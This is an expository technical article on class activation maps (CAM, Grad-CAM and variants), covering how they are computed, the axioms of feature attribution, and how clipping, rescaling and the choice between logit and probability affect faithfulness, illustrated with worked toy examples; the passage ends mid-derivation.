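# Class activation maps: their faithfulness to the model and the axioms of feature attribution

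## How a class activation map is made, and what is required of an explanation

A class activation map is a heat map over an image. Its warm colours mark the regions that, according to the method behind the map, a neural network relied on when it gave the image a label such as "dog" or "toothbrush". Developers use these maps to see whether a classifier responds to the object or to some shortcut in the background, an important check in fields like medical imaging. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the technique. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers that propose, refine or analyse such maps, excluding the many that only print one as an illustration.

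Class activation maps often look convincing, but it is harder to establish whether they describe the network accurately. Researchers have studied this question with axioms, which are formal conditions that any method of dividing credit among the parts of an input should meet, and with experiments on real networks and human readers. Both approaches require knowing exactly how a map is made.

### From pixels to a probability

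A colour image enters the network as a grid of pixels with three numbers each. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over that grid. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers in its window by learned weights and adds up the products. Most networks then apply a ReLU, the function max(0, z), which sets negative sums to zero. The results for one filter form a new grid, called its feature map or channel, with large values wherever the pattern the filter detects occurs. Early filters respond to patterns such as edges. Later layers take feature maps as their input, and their filters can respond to something closer to a muzzle or a wheel.

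Each cell of such a grid is called a position. All channels of a layer share the same positions, so each position has one number per channel. The grids get coarser through the network. In VGG-16, a classifier that many early papers on these maps used, the last convolutional layers have only 14 × 14 positions.

Whatever lies between the chosen feature maps and the class scores is the head. The simplest kind has two steps. Global average pooling replaces each feature map $A_k$ by its mean $F_k$, and a linear layer then computes a raw score, the logit, for each class $c$:

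$$S_c=\sum_k w_k^c F_k .$$

The weight $w_k^c$ expresses how strongly channel $k$ speaks for or against class $c$. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, $p_c = e^{S_c}/\sum_d e^{S_d}$.

A toy network with two channels and four positions makes this concrete. Suppose that for some image

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\2&0\end{pmatrix},$$

and that the class "dog" has weight 2 for channel 1 and −1 for channel 2. Both channels have mean 1, so the logit for "dog" is 2 − 1 = 1. If "cat" is the only other class and has logit 0, softmax gives "dog" a probability of about 0.73.

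### From the logit back to a map

Pooling destroys the information about where in the image a pattern was. Zhou and colleagues saw that one can recover it by changing the order of the sums. Instead of averaging each channel and then weighting the averages, weight the channels at each position first:

$$M_c(x,y)=\sum_k w_k^c A_k(x,y).$$

The mean of this map over all positions is exactly the logit. In the toy network the map has the values 8, −2, −2 and 0, and their mean is 1. (The original paper writes the pooling as a sum, so there the logit is the sum of the map. The difference is a constant factor. Its authors also fix the bias, a constant that a linear layer normally adds, at zero, and report little or no effect on accuracy.)

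CAM methods, as the whole family is called here, all start from a weighted sum of feature maps, and most of them share one recipe:

$$M(x,y)=\sum_k w_k A_k(x,y),$$

where $w_k$ is the channel weight, a single number for a whole feature map. Four operations then turn $M$ into a picture. Clipping replaces negative values by zero. Rescaling brings the values into the range from 0 to 1, and Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, distinguish two ways of doing it: dividing the clipped map by its maximum, or computing $(M-M_{\min})/(M_{\max}-M_{\min})$. Applied to a clipped map with at least one zero in it, the two formulas agree. The third operation enlarges the coarse grid to the size of the image, usually by interpolating between neighbouring positions, and the last one lays the result over the image in colour. The toy map becomes 8, 0, 0, 0 after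 clipping and 1, 0, 0, 0 after rescaling, so the top left quarter of the picture glows and the rest stays dark. The recipe has aged little. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) still clips, enlarges and applies the min-max formula.

CAM methods differ mainly in the channel weight. The original CAM takes it from the linear layer, which works only if the head consists of global average pooling and that one layer. Most classifiers of the time had a more complicated head, so Zhou and colleagues had to replace the last layers of AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet with this simple head and retrain the networks. In most cases this lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. They then used the maps to locate objects, drawing a box around the largest region in which the map exceeded 20% of its maximum. With some tuning of how the boxes were chosen, their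 best network, which was trained without any boxes, missed the object in 37.1% of the test images of a 2014 contest, allowing five guesses per image. AlexNet, trained with full supervision, had an error of 34.2%.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for surgery. Their channel weight is the gradient of the logit with respect to the feature map, averaged over its $Z$ positions:

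$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(x,y)} .$$

The gradient measures how much the logit would change if the activation at one position rose slightly, and it can be computed for any network trained in the usual way. For the simple head, $S_c$ has the same slope, $w_k^c/Z$, with respect to every cell of channel $k$, so the average is also $w_k^c/Z$ and Grad-CAM gives the CAM map divided by $Z$. In the toy network the Grad-CAM weights are 0.5 and −0.25, and the map is 2, −0.5, −0.5, 0, which is a quarter of the CAM map. Rescaling removes this factor. For more complicated heads the slope generally varies from position to position, and averaging discards that variation, though a later variant, HiResCAM, keeps it.

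Grad-CAM's advantage was that it works for any differentiable output, including the words of an image caption or the answer to a question about a picture. Selvaraju and colleagues recommended using the last convolutional layer, reasoning that its channels contain the most semantic information while still preserving spatial information. They found that maps from shallower layers located objects less well.

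Researchers later looked for better weights. Score-CAM, as Eshghi and colleagues describe it, multiplies the image by each enlarged feature map in turn and uses the resulting class score to weight that map. Ablation-CAM deletes a feature map and measures the effect on the score. LayerCAM replaces the single weight per channel with positive gradients at each position. Newer variants apply the same idea to vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches and have no convolutional feature maps in the ordinary sense.

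### Faithful, plausible, readable

People who praise or criticise a heat map may be judging its faithfulness, which is whether it agrees with what the model computed from, or its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to humans. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language models whose definitions are also used elsewhere, separates the two. An explanation can have either without the other. The paper's example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that seems to make sense but has nothing to do with how the model arrived at the prediction. This may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to be suspicious.

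For images, plausibility usually means that the map covers the object. Researchers measure it by comparing maps with boxes that people have drawn. A good match is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a classifier may use something outside the box, such as the leaf on which a butterfly sits. A faithful map then has to highlight the leaf, and it scores lower as a result.

Selvaraju and colleagues describe a case where an implausible map was useful. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, and it reached only 82% accuracy in testing. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hair. The search results were unbalanced, with men making up 78% of the doctors and women 93% of the nurses. When the training set included more female doctors and male nurses but stayed the same size, accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced test set. This is decent evidence that the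 maps pointed at something real, but not proof, because counting the men and women in the training pictures would have led to the same fix.

Plausibility has also shaped how the map is made. Selvaraju and colleagues clip negative values to keep only the features that support the class, and because negative values probably belong to other objects in the picture. As evidence, they report that the error in localising objects with bounding boxes rose from 59.65% to 74.98% without clipping. That is a good reason to clip if the goal is to locate an object, but it doesn't show that the clipped map is more faithful to the network, which used the negative values to compute the logit.

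*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, since the person who receives an explanation wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded to accept it. Faithfulness is the better goal but much harder to verify. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests (for images, mostly hiding parts of the picture), and different tests can give different results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, at least for language models.

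Readability is a separate matter, and concerns whether a reader can say what a value in the map means. The best description Kim and colleagues could give of a CAM value was, roughly, the feature value at this location before pooling and before softmax, relative to the largest such value in the same image. They concede that even experts would struggle with that description. Because each map is scaled to its own maximum, a value of 0.5 in two different images need not represent the same amount of evidence.

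A map can have a precise meaning and still not be what the reader needs. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) gives the example of squared-gradient maps. Such a map shows which changes would make a picture more or less of a car, but most people who look at it want to know what makes the picture a car.

### The axioms

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed axioms, or properties that an attribution method should have whatever the model, because they found no experiment that could tell apart the possible explanations for a result. If the score drops after someone alters the pixels that a map highlights, the map may be right, or the altered image may be unlike any in the training data. If a map misses the object, either the method or the model may be at fault.

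Let $f(x)$ be the output to explain, such as a logit, where the input $x$ has features $x_1,\dots,x_n$. The baseline $x'$ is a reference input that represents the absence of the features; for images it is often all black. An attribution method assigns each feature $i$ an attribution $a_i$.

An attribution is *complete* if nothing is left over:

$$\sum_i a_i=f(x)-f(x').$$

Sarpong and Commey (2026) show in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the choice of baseline matters, using the function $f=x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). They apply Integrated Gradients, proposed by Sundararajan and colleagues, which multiplies each feature's distance from the baseline by the average gradient along the straight line between baseline and input. The two features receive ½ each with the baseline (0, 0), but 0 and 1 with the baseline (1, 0), and both answers are complete. Where the output at the baseline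 is zero, the attributions add up to the output itself. Montavon and colleagues call this conservation, meaning that the score flows back through the network without loss at the nodes. Completeness also makes attributions easier to read, since one can add up those inside a box and report the object's share of the score.

*Sensitivity*, as Sundararajan and colleagues define it, requires that if an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$ differ only in feature $i$ and $f(x)\neq f(x')$, then $a_i\neq 0$. A plain gradient can violate this. Take $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$, with baseline 0 and input 2. The output rises from 0 to 1, but the function is flat from $x=1$ onwards, so the gradient at 2 is zero and the feature receives zero attribution even though it alone caused the change. Every complete method satisfies sensitivity because it must attribute the whole difference in output to the one feature that changed.

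The counterpart is the *dummy* axiom, which requires that $a_i=0$ if $f$ does not depend on $x_i$. Sundararajan and colleagues list it as a second part of sensitivity, and Kim and colleagues also use "sensitivity" for both requirements.

*Implementation invariance* means that two networks get the same attributions if $f_1(x)=f_2(x)$ for every $x$. Training can produce different weights that compute the same function, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) argues that without this axiom, attributions may carry information about the architecture. Gradients with respect to the input satisfy the axiom, since they depend only on the function.

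*Symmetry* requires that $a_i=a_j$ if swapping $x_i$ and $x_j$ never changes $f$ and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. *Linearity* requires that the attributions for $\alpha f_1+\beta f_2$ be $\alpha$ times those for $f_1$ plus $\beta$ times those for $f_2$.

*Continuity* comes from Montavon and colleagues. Nearly identical inputs should get nearly identical explanations, provided that $f$ itself is continuous. They measure violations by the largest value of

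$$\frac{\lVert a(x)-a(\tilde x)\rVert_1}{\lVert x-\tilde x\rVert_2}$$

over all pairs of different inputs $x$ and $\tilde x$. Their example is $f=\max(x_1,x_2)$. Gradients give all the credit to $x_1$ when it is slightly larger and all of it to $x_2$ as soon as the order flips, although the output barely moves. A finite value of the ratio is in fact a stronger property than continuity, and Sarpong and Commey list it separately as Lipschitz stability.

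Several of these conditions are much older than deep learning. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how the players of a cooperative game should divide what they earn together, given the amount $v(S)$ that each coalition $S$ could earn alone. As Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, sets out, Shapley needed only efficiency, symmetry and linearity, and exactly one rule satisfies them all:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S)-v(S\setminus\{i\})\bigr].$$

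Player $i$ receives the average amount they add on joining, over all orders in which the players might arrive. Shapley's efficiency axiom states that any group $T$ that accounts for all the earnings also receives all of them. This axiom includes both completeness and dummy. If a player who contributes nothing is added to $T$, the larger group still accounts for the same total, so the new player's share must be zero. When the rule is applied to a classifier, the features are the players and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present.

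### One word for two rules, and three things to apply them to

The word "sensitivity" also has a stricter meaning. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, use it for the rule that an attribution equals the change in the output when one removes the feature:

$$a_i=f(x)-f(x\setminus x_i),$$

where $x\setminus x_i$ is the input with feature $i$ set to its baseline value, usually zero. The gap between the two meanings is wide. For $f=x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), removing either feature brings the output down from 1 to 0, so under the strict rule each feature gets 1. The attributions then sum to 2, while completeness with a zero baseline allows only 1. No method can satisfy both conditions for this function. Integrated Gradients, with ½ for each feature, is complete and passes the non-zero rule, and it fails the strict one. A statement that some method "satisfies sensitivity" is therefore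 worth little until one knows which rule its author meant.

It is just as important to know what the features are. Sundararajan and colleagues have pixels in mind when they write about images. Kim and colleagues state the axioms for positions, and Fu and colleagues restate theirs for channels, so that the strict rule becomes

$$S_c(A)-S_c(A\setminus A_k)=\sum_{x,y}w_kA_k(x,y).$$

The toy network shows that enlarging a map can break these axioms. Before clipping, its Grad-CAM map is 2, −0.5, −0.5, 0, and the values sum to 1, which is the logit. Deleting channel 1 lowers the logit by 2, and channel 1 contributes 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the map. Deleting the top left position from both channels also lowers the logit by 2, which is the map's value there. The map therefore satisfies the strict rule for both channels and positions. If each value is copied onto four pixels, the sum grows to 4 and the map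 no longer satisfies completeness. Dividing by four would restore the sum, but no constant factor would make the map satisfy the dummy axiom. If the first layer's filters ignore one of those pixels, that pixel still gets the value of its position.

An axiom about input features sometimes has no clear meaning for a map over positions. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) concludes that this is true of an axiom about redundant input features when it is applied to Grad-CAM++, a Grad-CAM variant that builds its weights from higher-order derivatives.

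Grad-CAM also satisfies implementation invariance for the head but not for the whole network. It uses the gradient of the logit with respect to the chosen feature maps, which depends only on the function the head computes, so two heads that compute the same function yield the same map. But two whole networks can give the same output for every image and still have different feature maps, and then their Grad-CAM maps may differ. Fu and colleagues count gradient-based CAM methods among those that break the axiom, because the maps depend on the choice of layer.

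A claim that a map is complete must also specify the output. Fu and colleagues ask whether a map adds up to the logit, while Kim and colleagues ask whether it adds up to the probability. The toy map sums to 1, which equals the logit of "dog" but not its probability of 0.73, so the map is complete only for the logit.

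## What clipping and rescaling do to the original map

A head made of global average pooling and one linear layer is the best case for a class activation map, because the weighted sum of feature maps divides the logit exactly among the positions. Clipping and rescaling that sum to make a picture partly destroys this property. A more basic problem is that the map explains a logit, while the classifier's answer is a probability.

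### An exact division of the logit

With this head, the logit is the mean of the raw map $M_c$ (the map before clipping) over its $Z$ positions, plus the bias $b_c$ that Zhou and colleagues fixed at zero:

$$S_c=\frac1Z\sum_{x,y}M_c(x,y)+b_c .$$

Each position contributes $M_c(x,y)/Z$ to the logit $S_c$. The bias $b_c$ is the logit the head would give if all feature maps were zero, so it is not assigned to any position. With all-zero feature maps as the baseline, the contributions add up to $S_c-b_c$, as completeness requires.

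Setting all channels to zero at one position lowers the logit by that position's contribution, $M_c(x,y)/Z$, whatever the other positions contain. A position therefore adds the same amount regardless of the order in which positions are added, so its Shapley value equals its contribution. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, also treats the positions as players and arrives at the original CAM.

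Take the toy network again, with an image to which channel 2 responds in the bottom row:

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The weights for "dog" are still 2 and −1. Let both weights for "cat" be 0, so that its logit is always 0, and leave out the biases. The raw map for "dog" is

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}8&0\\-2&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its mean is 1, which is the logit, and the four contributions are 2, 0, −0.5 and −0.5.

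With this head, the three best-known methods, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, produce the same map up to the factor $1/Z$. The gradient is the same at every position of a channel, so Grad-CAM produces $M_c/Z$. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position, which is that same number, so it also produces $M_c/Z$. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) proves the equivalence and lists ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet among the architectures with such a head.

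The proof assumes that the feature maps come directly before pooling. To compare Grad-CAM with HiResCAM, Draelos and Carin had to build variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling step. The results in *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) fit the algebra. On a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM and Fu and colleagues' variant, XGrad-CAM, had the same scores to two decimals in every masking test. On VGG-16, which has several layers in its head, the scores differed.

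### What is left in the picture

Clipping turns the toy map into 8, 0, 0, 0, which has a mean of 2, twice the logit. In general, clipping raises the map's mean by the total magnitude of the negative values it removes, divided by $Z$.

Cai defends clipping the finished map by arguing that positions with positive values raise the output and so should be highlighted. But he also writes that some regions may count against the prediction, which suggests treating the unclipped map as the actual explanation.

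Selvaraju and colleagues show the other half of the map by reversing the sign of the gradient and clipping again. The result, which they call a counterfactual explanation, highlights the regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class. For the simple head, this second map contains exactly what clipping removed from the first, so a reader could rebuild the raw map if the two were shown on a common scale. If each is scaled to its own maximum, however, the −2s in the toy map look as bright as the 8.

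Dividing by the maximum keeps the ratios between positive values but discards their size. Suppose the weight of channel 2 for "dog" were −3 instead of −1. The raw map would be 8, 0, −6, −6, the logit would be −1, and the probability of "dog" would be 0.27, so the network would predict "cat". The displayed map for "dog" would still be 1, 0, 0, 0, so you can't tell from it whether the logit is positive or negative.

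A 2016 experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues shows something similar on a real network. They made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a cat and a dog until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, about $10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They present this as robustness to adversarial noise, which is a strength for locating objects. But it also means that a crisp map for a class doesn't indicate that the network gave that class a high probability.

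The magnitude of a map's values, which rescaling discards, can be useful. In another test, Selvaraju and colleagues used a threshold on each map's maximum to decide whether a predicted class was in the image. Counting both correct locations and correct rejections, Grad-CAM was right in 70.58% of cases, compared with 60.30% for an older method. This test would not work on rescaled maps, because their maximums are all 1.

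Applying the min-max formula to the unclipped map has a different drawback, which is that zero no longer means "no effect". The formula turns 8, 0, −2, −2 into 1, 0.2, 0, 0. The top right position, where both channels are zero, gets 0.2, while the two positions that count against the class get 0.

### Which axioms break, and where

Kim and colleagues checked the displayed map against three axioms, treating positions as the features and the probability as the output, and found that it violates all three.

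Completeness is the simplest case. The displayed toy map sums to 1, whereas the probability of "dog" is 0.73. (That the sum equals the logit is a coincidence. Doubling all activations would double the logit and leave the picture as it is.)

Clipping violates the sensitivity axiom because it sets positions to zero even when they affect the output. Deleting one of the bottom positions raises the logit from 1 to 1.5 and the probability from 0.73 to 0.82, yet the displayed value there is 0. The min-max formula instead sets the smallest value to zero, whatever that position's effect on the output.

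The argument about implementation invariance starts from a property of softmax. Adding the same number $t$ to every logit changes nothing, because the factor $e^t$ cancels:

$$\frac{e^{S_c+t}}{\sum_d e^{S_d+t}}=\frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_d e^{S_d}} .$$

Kim and colleagues add a constant to the map of every class before pooling. In the toy network, add 4 at each position for both classes. The logits become 5 and 4 and the probability of "dog" stays at 0.73, but the map changes:

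$$\begin{pmatrix}8&0\\-2&-2\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}12&4\\2&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad\text{displayed:}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}1&0.33\\0.17&0.17\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two classifiers give identical answers but now have visibly different explanations. Kim and colleagues point out that min-max scaling solves this problem, and the unclipped map does become 1, 0.2, 0, 0 for both classifiers. Scaling fails if clipping comes first, because the original map then becomes 1, 0, 0, 0.

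A defender of CAM could reply that a constant is just a bias, which $M_c$ leaves out. Kim and colleagues can include it in the map because pooling and the linear layer can be applied in either order. A network may therefore compute one map per class, with the bias added at every position, and then average each map. Computing the map from the weights and the original feature maps keeps the constant out.

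Oh and Noh describe a shift that adds a number $\delta$ to the weight of one channel $i$ in every class. For any image, all logits then change by the same amount, $\delta F_i$, so the probabilities stay the same. The map changes by $\delta A_i(x,y)$, and no rescaling formula can remove this change because it varies from position to position. In the example, the probability of "dog" stays at 0.73 under both of the following shifts. Adding 3 to the weights of channel 2 turns the raw map for "dog" into 8, 0, 4, 4, and the bottom row, previously dark, is displayed at half strength. Subtracting 3 from the weights of channel 1 gives −4, 0, −2, −2, and the picture is blank after clipping.

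The raw map must also be checked, separately for the logit and the probability, to find out which axiom violations come from the display step. In these checks, the raw map is divided by $Z$, the baseline is a set of empty feature maps, and implementation invariance applies only to the head.

| Axiom | Raw map, logit explained | Displayed map, logit explained | Either map, probability explained |
|---|---|---|---|
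| Completeness | kept | broken | broken |
| Sensitivity | kept | broken | broken |
| Implementation invariance | kept | kept | broken |

The entries in the last column follow from the fact that the probability of "dog" also depends on the scores of rival classes. If a position raises the scores of "dog" and "cat" equally, it gets a positive value in the map for "dog", although deleting it leaves the probability of "dog" unchanged. The map gives zero to a position that affects only the "cat" score, even though that position changes the probability of "dog".

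For the logit, the map loses completeness and sensitivity only when it is clipped and rescaled for display. A signed colour scale labelled with the actual values would restore both. The raw map already depends on an arbitrary shift, because it explains a single logit.

### How arbitrary the shift is in practice

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) state the most general form of the objection in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Adding the same function of the image to every logit can give the logits' gradients almost any structure without changing the probabilities. They conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) argues that, because softmax cancels a shift shared by all logits, training does not push the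 network to relate that shift to the image in any systematic way.

This is less of a problem for ordinary networks than it sounds. The usual training loss is $-\ln p_t$, where $t$ is the correct class. Its derivative with respect to the logit of class $c$ is $p_c-1$ for the correct class and $p_c$ for all others, and these derivatives sum to zero. Multiplying each by $F_k$ gives the derivative with respect to the weight $w_k^c$, so each channel's weight updates also sum to zero over the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the sum of a channel's weights, and with it the part shared by all classes, at its random starting value. With a thousand classes, the starting weights largely cancel. Weight decay, a common addition that shrinks all weights a little at each step, also pulls the sum towards zero.

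Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) report a result in *DiffGradCAM* that agrees with this. They computed Grad-CAM maps for a class's logit minus the mean of all other logits, which does not change when the same amount is added to every logit. On 5,000 ImageNet images and four networks (DenseNet-121, ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and ConvNeXt-Tiny), these maps were almost identical to ordinary Grad-CAM maps, with a mean squared difference below 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. If each channel's weights sum to zero over $C$ classes, subtracting the mean of the other logits multiplies the weights by $C/(C-1)$, or 1.001 for a thousand classes, and rescaling removes that factor. Piland and colleagues explain the similarity differently, saying that the gradients of all logits sum to zero because softmax outputs sum to one, but this is guaranteed only for the gradients of the probabilities.

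The shift is a serious objection to how the map is defined, but it causes little error on standard ImageNet classifiers. The error can be larger with two or three classes, because the random starting values average out less well, and someone who wants to mislead can still choose any shift they like.

To address this problem, Oh and Noh train a second head that gives each class its own yes-or-no output in place of softmax. Adding the same amount to every class score would change these outputs, so training determines that amount. But the label still comes from the original head, so the map explains a different classifier from the one that made the decision. The results also vary more than their summary suggests. One measure is the percentage by which the class score falls when the image is multiplied by the map. For CAM, this drop shrank from 44.17% to 13.86% on a ResNet-50 trained on bird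 species, but grew from 31.45% to 43.58% on a VGG-16 trained on car models.

### Logit or probability

One way to remove the shift is to explain the probability $p_c$ instead of the logit $S_c$. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, found implementations of Grad-CAM that do this, although the original method uses the logit. They argue that the loss for a correctly classified image depends only on $p_c$, so the gradient of $p_c$ captures an activation's full effect on the loss, while the gradient of $S_c$ misses the activation's effect on the other classes.

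Cai works out how the two kinds of map are related. Let $E_c$ be the unclipped Grad-CAM map for the logit of class $c$. If that logit rises slightly, $p_c$ rises at the rate $p_c(1-p_c)$; if the logit of a rival $k$ rises, $p_c$ falls at the rate $p_cp_k$. Collecting the terms gives the map for the probability:

$$E_c^{\text{prob}}=p_c\sum_{k\neq c}p_k\,(E_c-E_k).$$

The probability map subtracts each competing class's map in proportion to that class's probability, and anything that all classes share cancels. In one of Cai's examples, a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, the logit map for "tiger cat" on a ResNet-18 also highlights the dog, while the probability map does not.

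The formula also predicts that when two classes hold nearly all the probability, their maps are near-negatives of each other. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) observed this, describing the probability maps of two dominant classes as almost complementary, while the logit maps differed mainly in intensity.

The values of the probability map no longer sum exactly to the change in probability, because the probability is a curved function of the activations and a gradient describes only small changes. In the toy network, the probability of "dog" rises by 0.23, from 0.5 with empty feature maps to 0.73, but the map sums to 0.20. The gap widens as the network becomes more certain. If all activations were ten times as large, the logit would be 10 and the probability would rise by almost 0.5, but the map would sum to about 0.0005.

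Rescaling can enlarge tiny values, but only if the computer has stored them accurately. Cai shows a picture of an axolotl to which ResNet-18 assigns a probability above $1-10^{-15}$. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to 1, and the probability map fails to highlight the animal. Using the logarithm of the probability, a third option that Lerma and Lucas raise, makes little difference to Grad-CAM because it divides the whole map by the probability $p_c$, which rescaling undoes. In their trials, the two versions were barely distinguishable.

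Because of such vanishing gradients, Lerma and Lucas suggest that Grad-CAM may do better with logits, and that methods that accumulate gradients along a path, like Integrated Gradients, may do better with probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found the reverse, with CAM methods performing better when explaining probabilities and integration-based methods when explaining logits. The benchmark result is stronger evidence, since Lerma and Lucas reason mostly from the formulas and a few preliminary trials. But the benchmark relies on backdoors, which are triggers planted in the network on purpose, so its result may not hold for natural images.

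Cai proposes a compromise called ReST, short for Residual Softmax Target-Class. It explains the sum of the logit and the logarithm of the probability:

$$U=S_c+\ln p_c,\qquad E_c^{\text{ReST}}=E_c+\sum_{k\neq c}p_k\,(E_c-E_k).$$

The added $E_c$ term keeps the map from fading when the rival classes' probabilities approach zero. In Cai's examples, the ReST map highlights the axolotl and leaves out the boxer.

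However, the same term makes the map sensitive to the shift again. Adding 3 to the weights of channel 2 once more leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the bottom row of the displayed ReST map goes from 0 to 0.34, compared with 0.5 for the plain logit map. When the network is very confident, the sum over rivals disappears and the ReST map is just the logit map. The values in a ReST map are also hard to explain, because nobody uses the sum of a logit and a log-probability for anything else.

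### The difference between two logits

The difference between two logits doesn't have this defect. Dividing one softmax probability by another gives

$$S_a-S_b=\ln\frac{p_a}{p_b},$$

so the probabilities determine the difference completely. For the simple head its raw map is $M_a-M_b$, with the difference of the logits as its mean, apart from the biases. Any shift that the two classes share cancels at every position. Unclipped and divided by $Z$, this map satisfies completeness, sensitivity and implementation invariance of the head all at once, for an output that is more than an intermediate result. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) explains the same margin between a class and a rival, although it divides the margin among learned concepts instead of positions.

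Two class maps have to be subtracted before they are rescaled for display. Suppose both toy classes have been shifted by 4 at every position. The raw maps are 12, 4, 2, 2 for "dog" and 4, 4, 4, 4 for "cat", and the shift cancels in their difference, which is 8, 0, −2, −2. If each map is first divided by its own maximum, they become 1, 0.33, 0.17, 0.17 and 1, 1, 1, 1, and no position appears to favour "dog". Kim and colleagues compared pairs of bird species by subtracting maps already scaled to the range from 0 to 1, so their CAM differences are not maps of a logit difference.

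A difference map answers a narrower question than people usually ask. It shows why the network favours "dog" over "cat", and an ImageNet class has 999 rivals. Piland and colleagues tried two ways of combining them besides the mean. One subtracts only the largest rival logit, which amounts to choosing the strongest competitor for each image. The other subtracts a smooth version of the maximum, $\ln\sum_{k\neq c}e^{S_k}$, up to a constant. What remains is $\ln\bigl(p_c/(1-p_c)\bigr)$, the log-odds of the class against all others together, and its map is

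$$E_c-\sum_{k\neq c}\frac{p_k}{1-p_c}\,E_k .$$

This map is the probability map divided by $p_c(1-p_c)$, so in exact arithmetic the two produce the same picture. But the rival classes' weights now sum to 1, and the map does not fade, however confident the network is. It serves the same purpose as ReST without bringing back the shift, but it is still the gradient of a nonlinear function and does not satisfy completeness.

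On ImageNet these maps looked quite different from Grad-CAM. The mean squared difference was between 0.03 and 0.09 for the largest rival and between 0.006 and 0.085 for the smooth version. The smooth version's difference on ResNet-50 was 0.066, a typical deviation of about a quarter of the colour scale. Piland and colleagues recommend the mean because its maps resemble Grad-CAM. But Grad-CAM ignores the closest rivals, so resembling it is a weak reason to prefer a map if the aim is to explain the probability. On these networks, bringing in the strongest rivals changed the maps far more than removing the arbitrary shift did.

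## Averaging the gradient over positions: how Grad-CAM highlights what the model does not use

A head with global average pooling gives every position of a channel the same weight, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree there. Many other heads treat positions differently. In VGG-16, the last feature maps feed into a dense layer, which has a separate weight for every channel at every position. A wheel near the bottom of the picture can raise the "car" score a lot, while the same pattern near the top has no effect. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over positions to get one weight per channel, so it can highlight positions that had no effect on the score.

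### What one number per channel leaves out

The smallest case is a single channel with four positions and a head that consists of one linear layer without a bias:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad w=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The logit is 2 · 3 + 2 · 1 + 0 · 2 + 0 · 0 = 8, and all of it comes from the top row. The gradient of the logit at each position is simply the weight there, so the four gradients are 2, 2, 0 and 0. Grad-CAM averages them, gets 1, and multiplies the whole feature map by that number:

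$$M^{\text{Grad-CAM}}=1\cdot A=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

A third of the map (2 out of 6) now lies in the bottom row, where the head has zero weight. In the displayed picture, the bottom left position has a brightness of 0.67 and the top right 0.33, although the top right added 2 to the logit and the bottom left added nothing. Deleting the bottom left position would leave the logit at 8, so the map violates the dummy axiom. It also violates completeness, because its values sum to 6 rather than 8.

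Very different heads can produce this map. With the weights 0, 0, 2, 2, the logit is 4 and comes entirely from the bottom left position. With 3, 3, −1, −1, the bottom left position lowers the logit by 2. The average weight is still 1 in both cases, and Grad-CAM uses only the average, so the map is the same. With 2, 2, −2, −2, the average is zero, so the map is blank even though the logit is 4.

Draelos and Carin described this fault in 2020 as a restriction on each channel's contribution to the map. The contribution's values always have the same relative sizes as those in the channel's feature map, and their signs are either all the same or all reversed. If the head strengthens a channel in one corner and reverses it in another, averaging the gradient removes that difference from the map.

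The amount missing from the sum has a simple expression. For one channel with gradients $g$ and activations $A$ over $Z$ positions,

$$\sum_{x,y} g(x,y)\,A(x,y)=Z\,\bar g\,\bar A+Z\,\operatorname{cov}(g,A),$$

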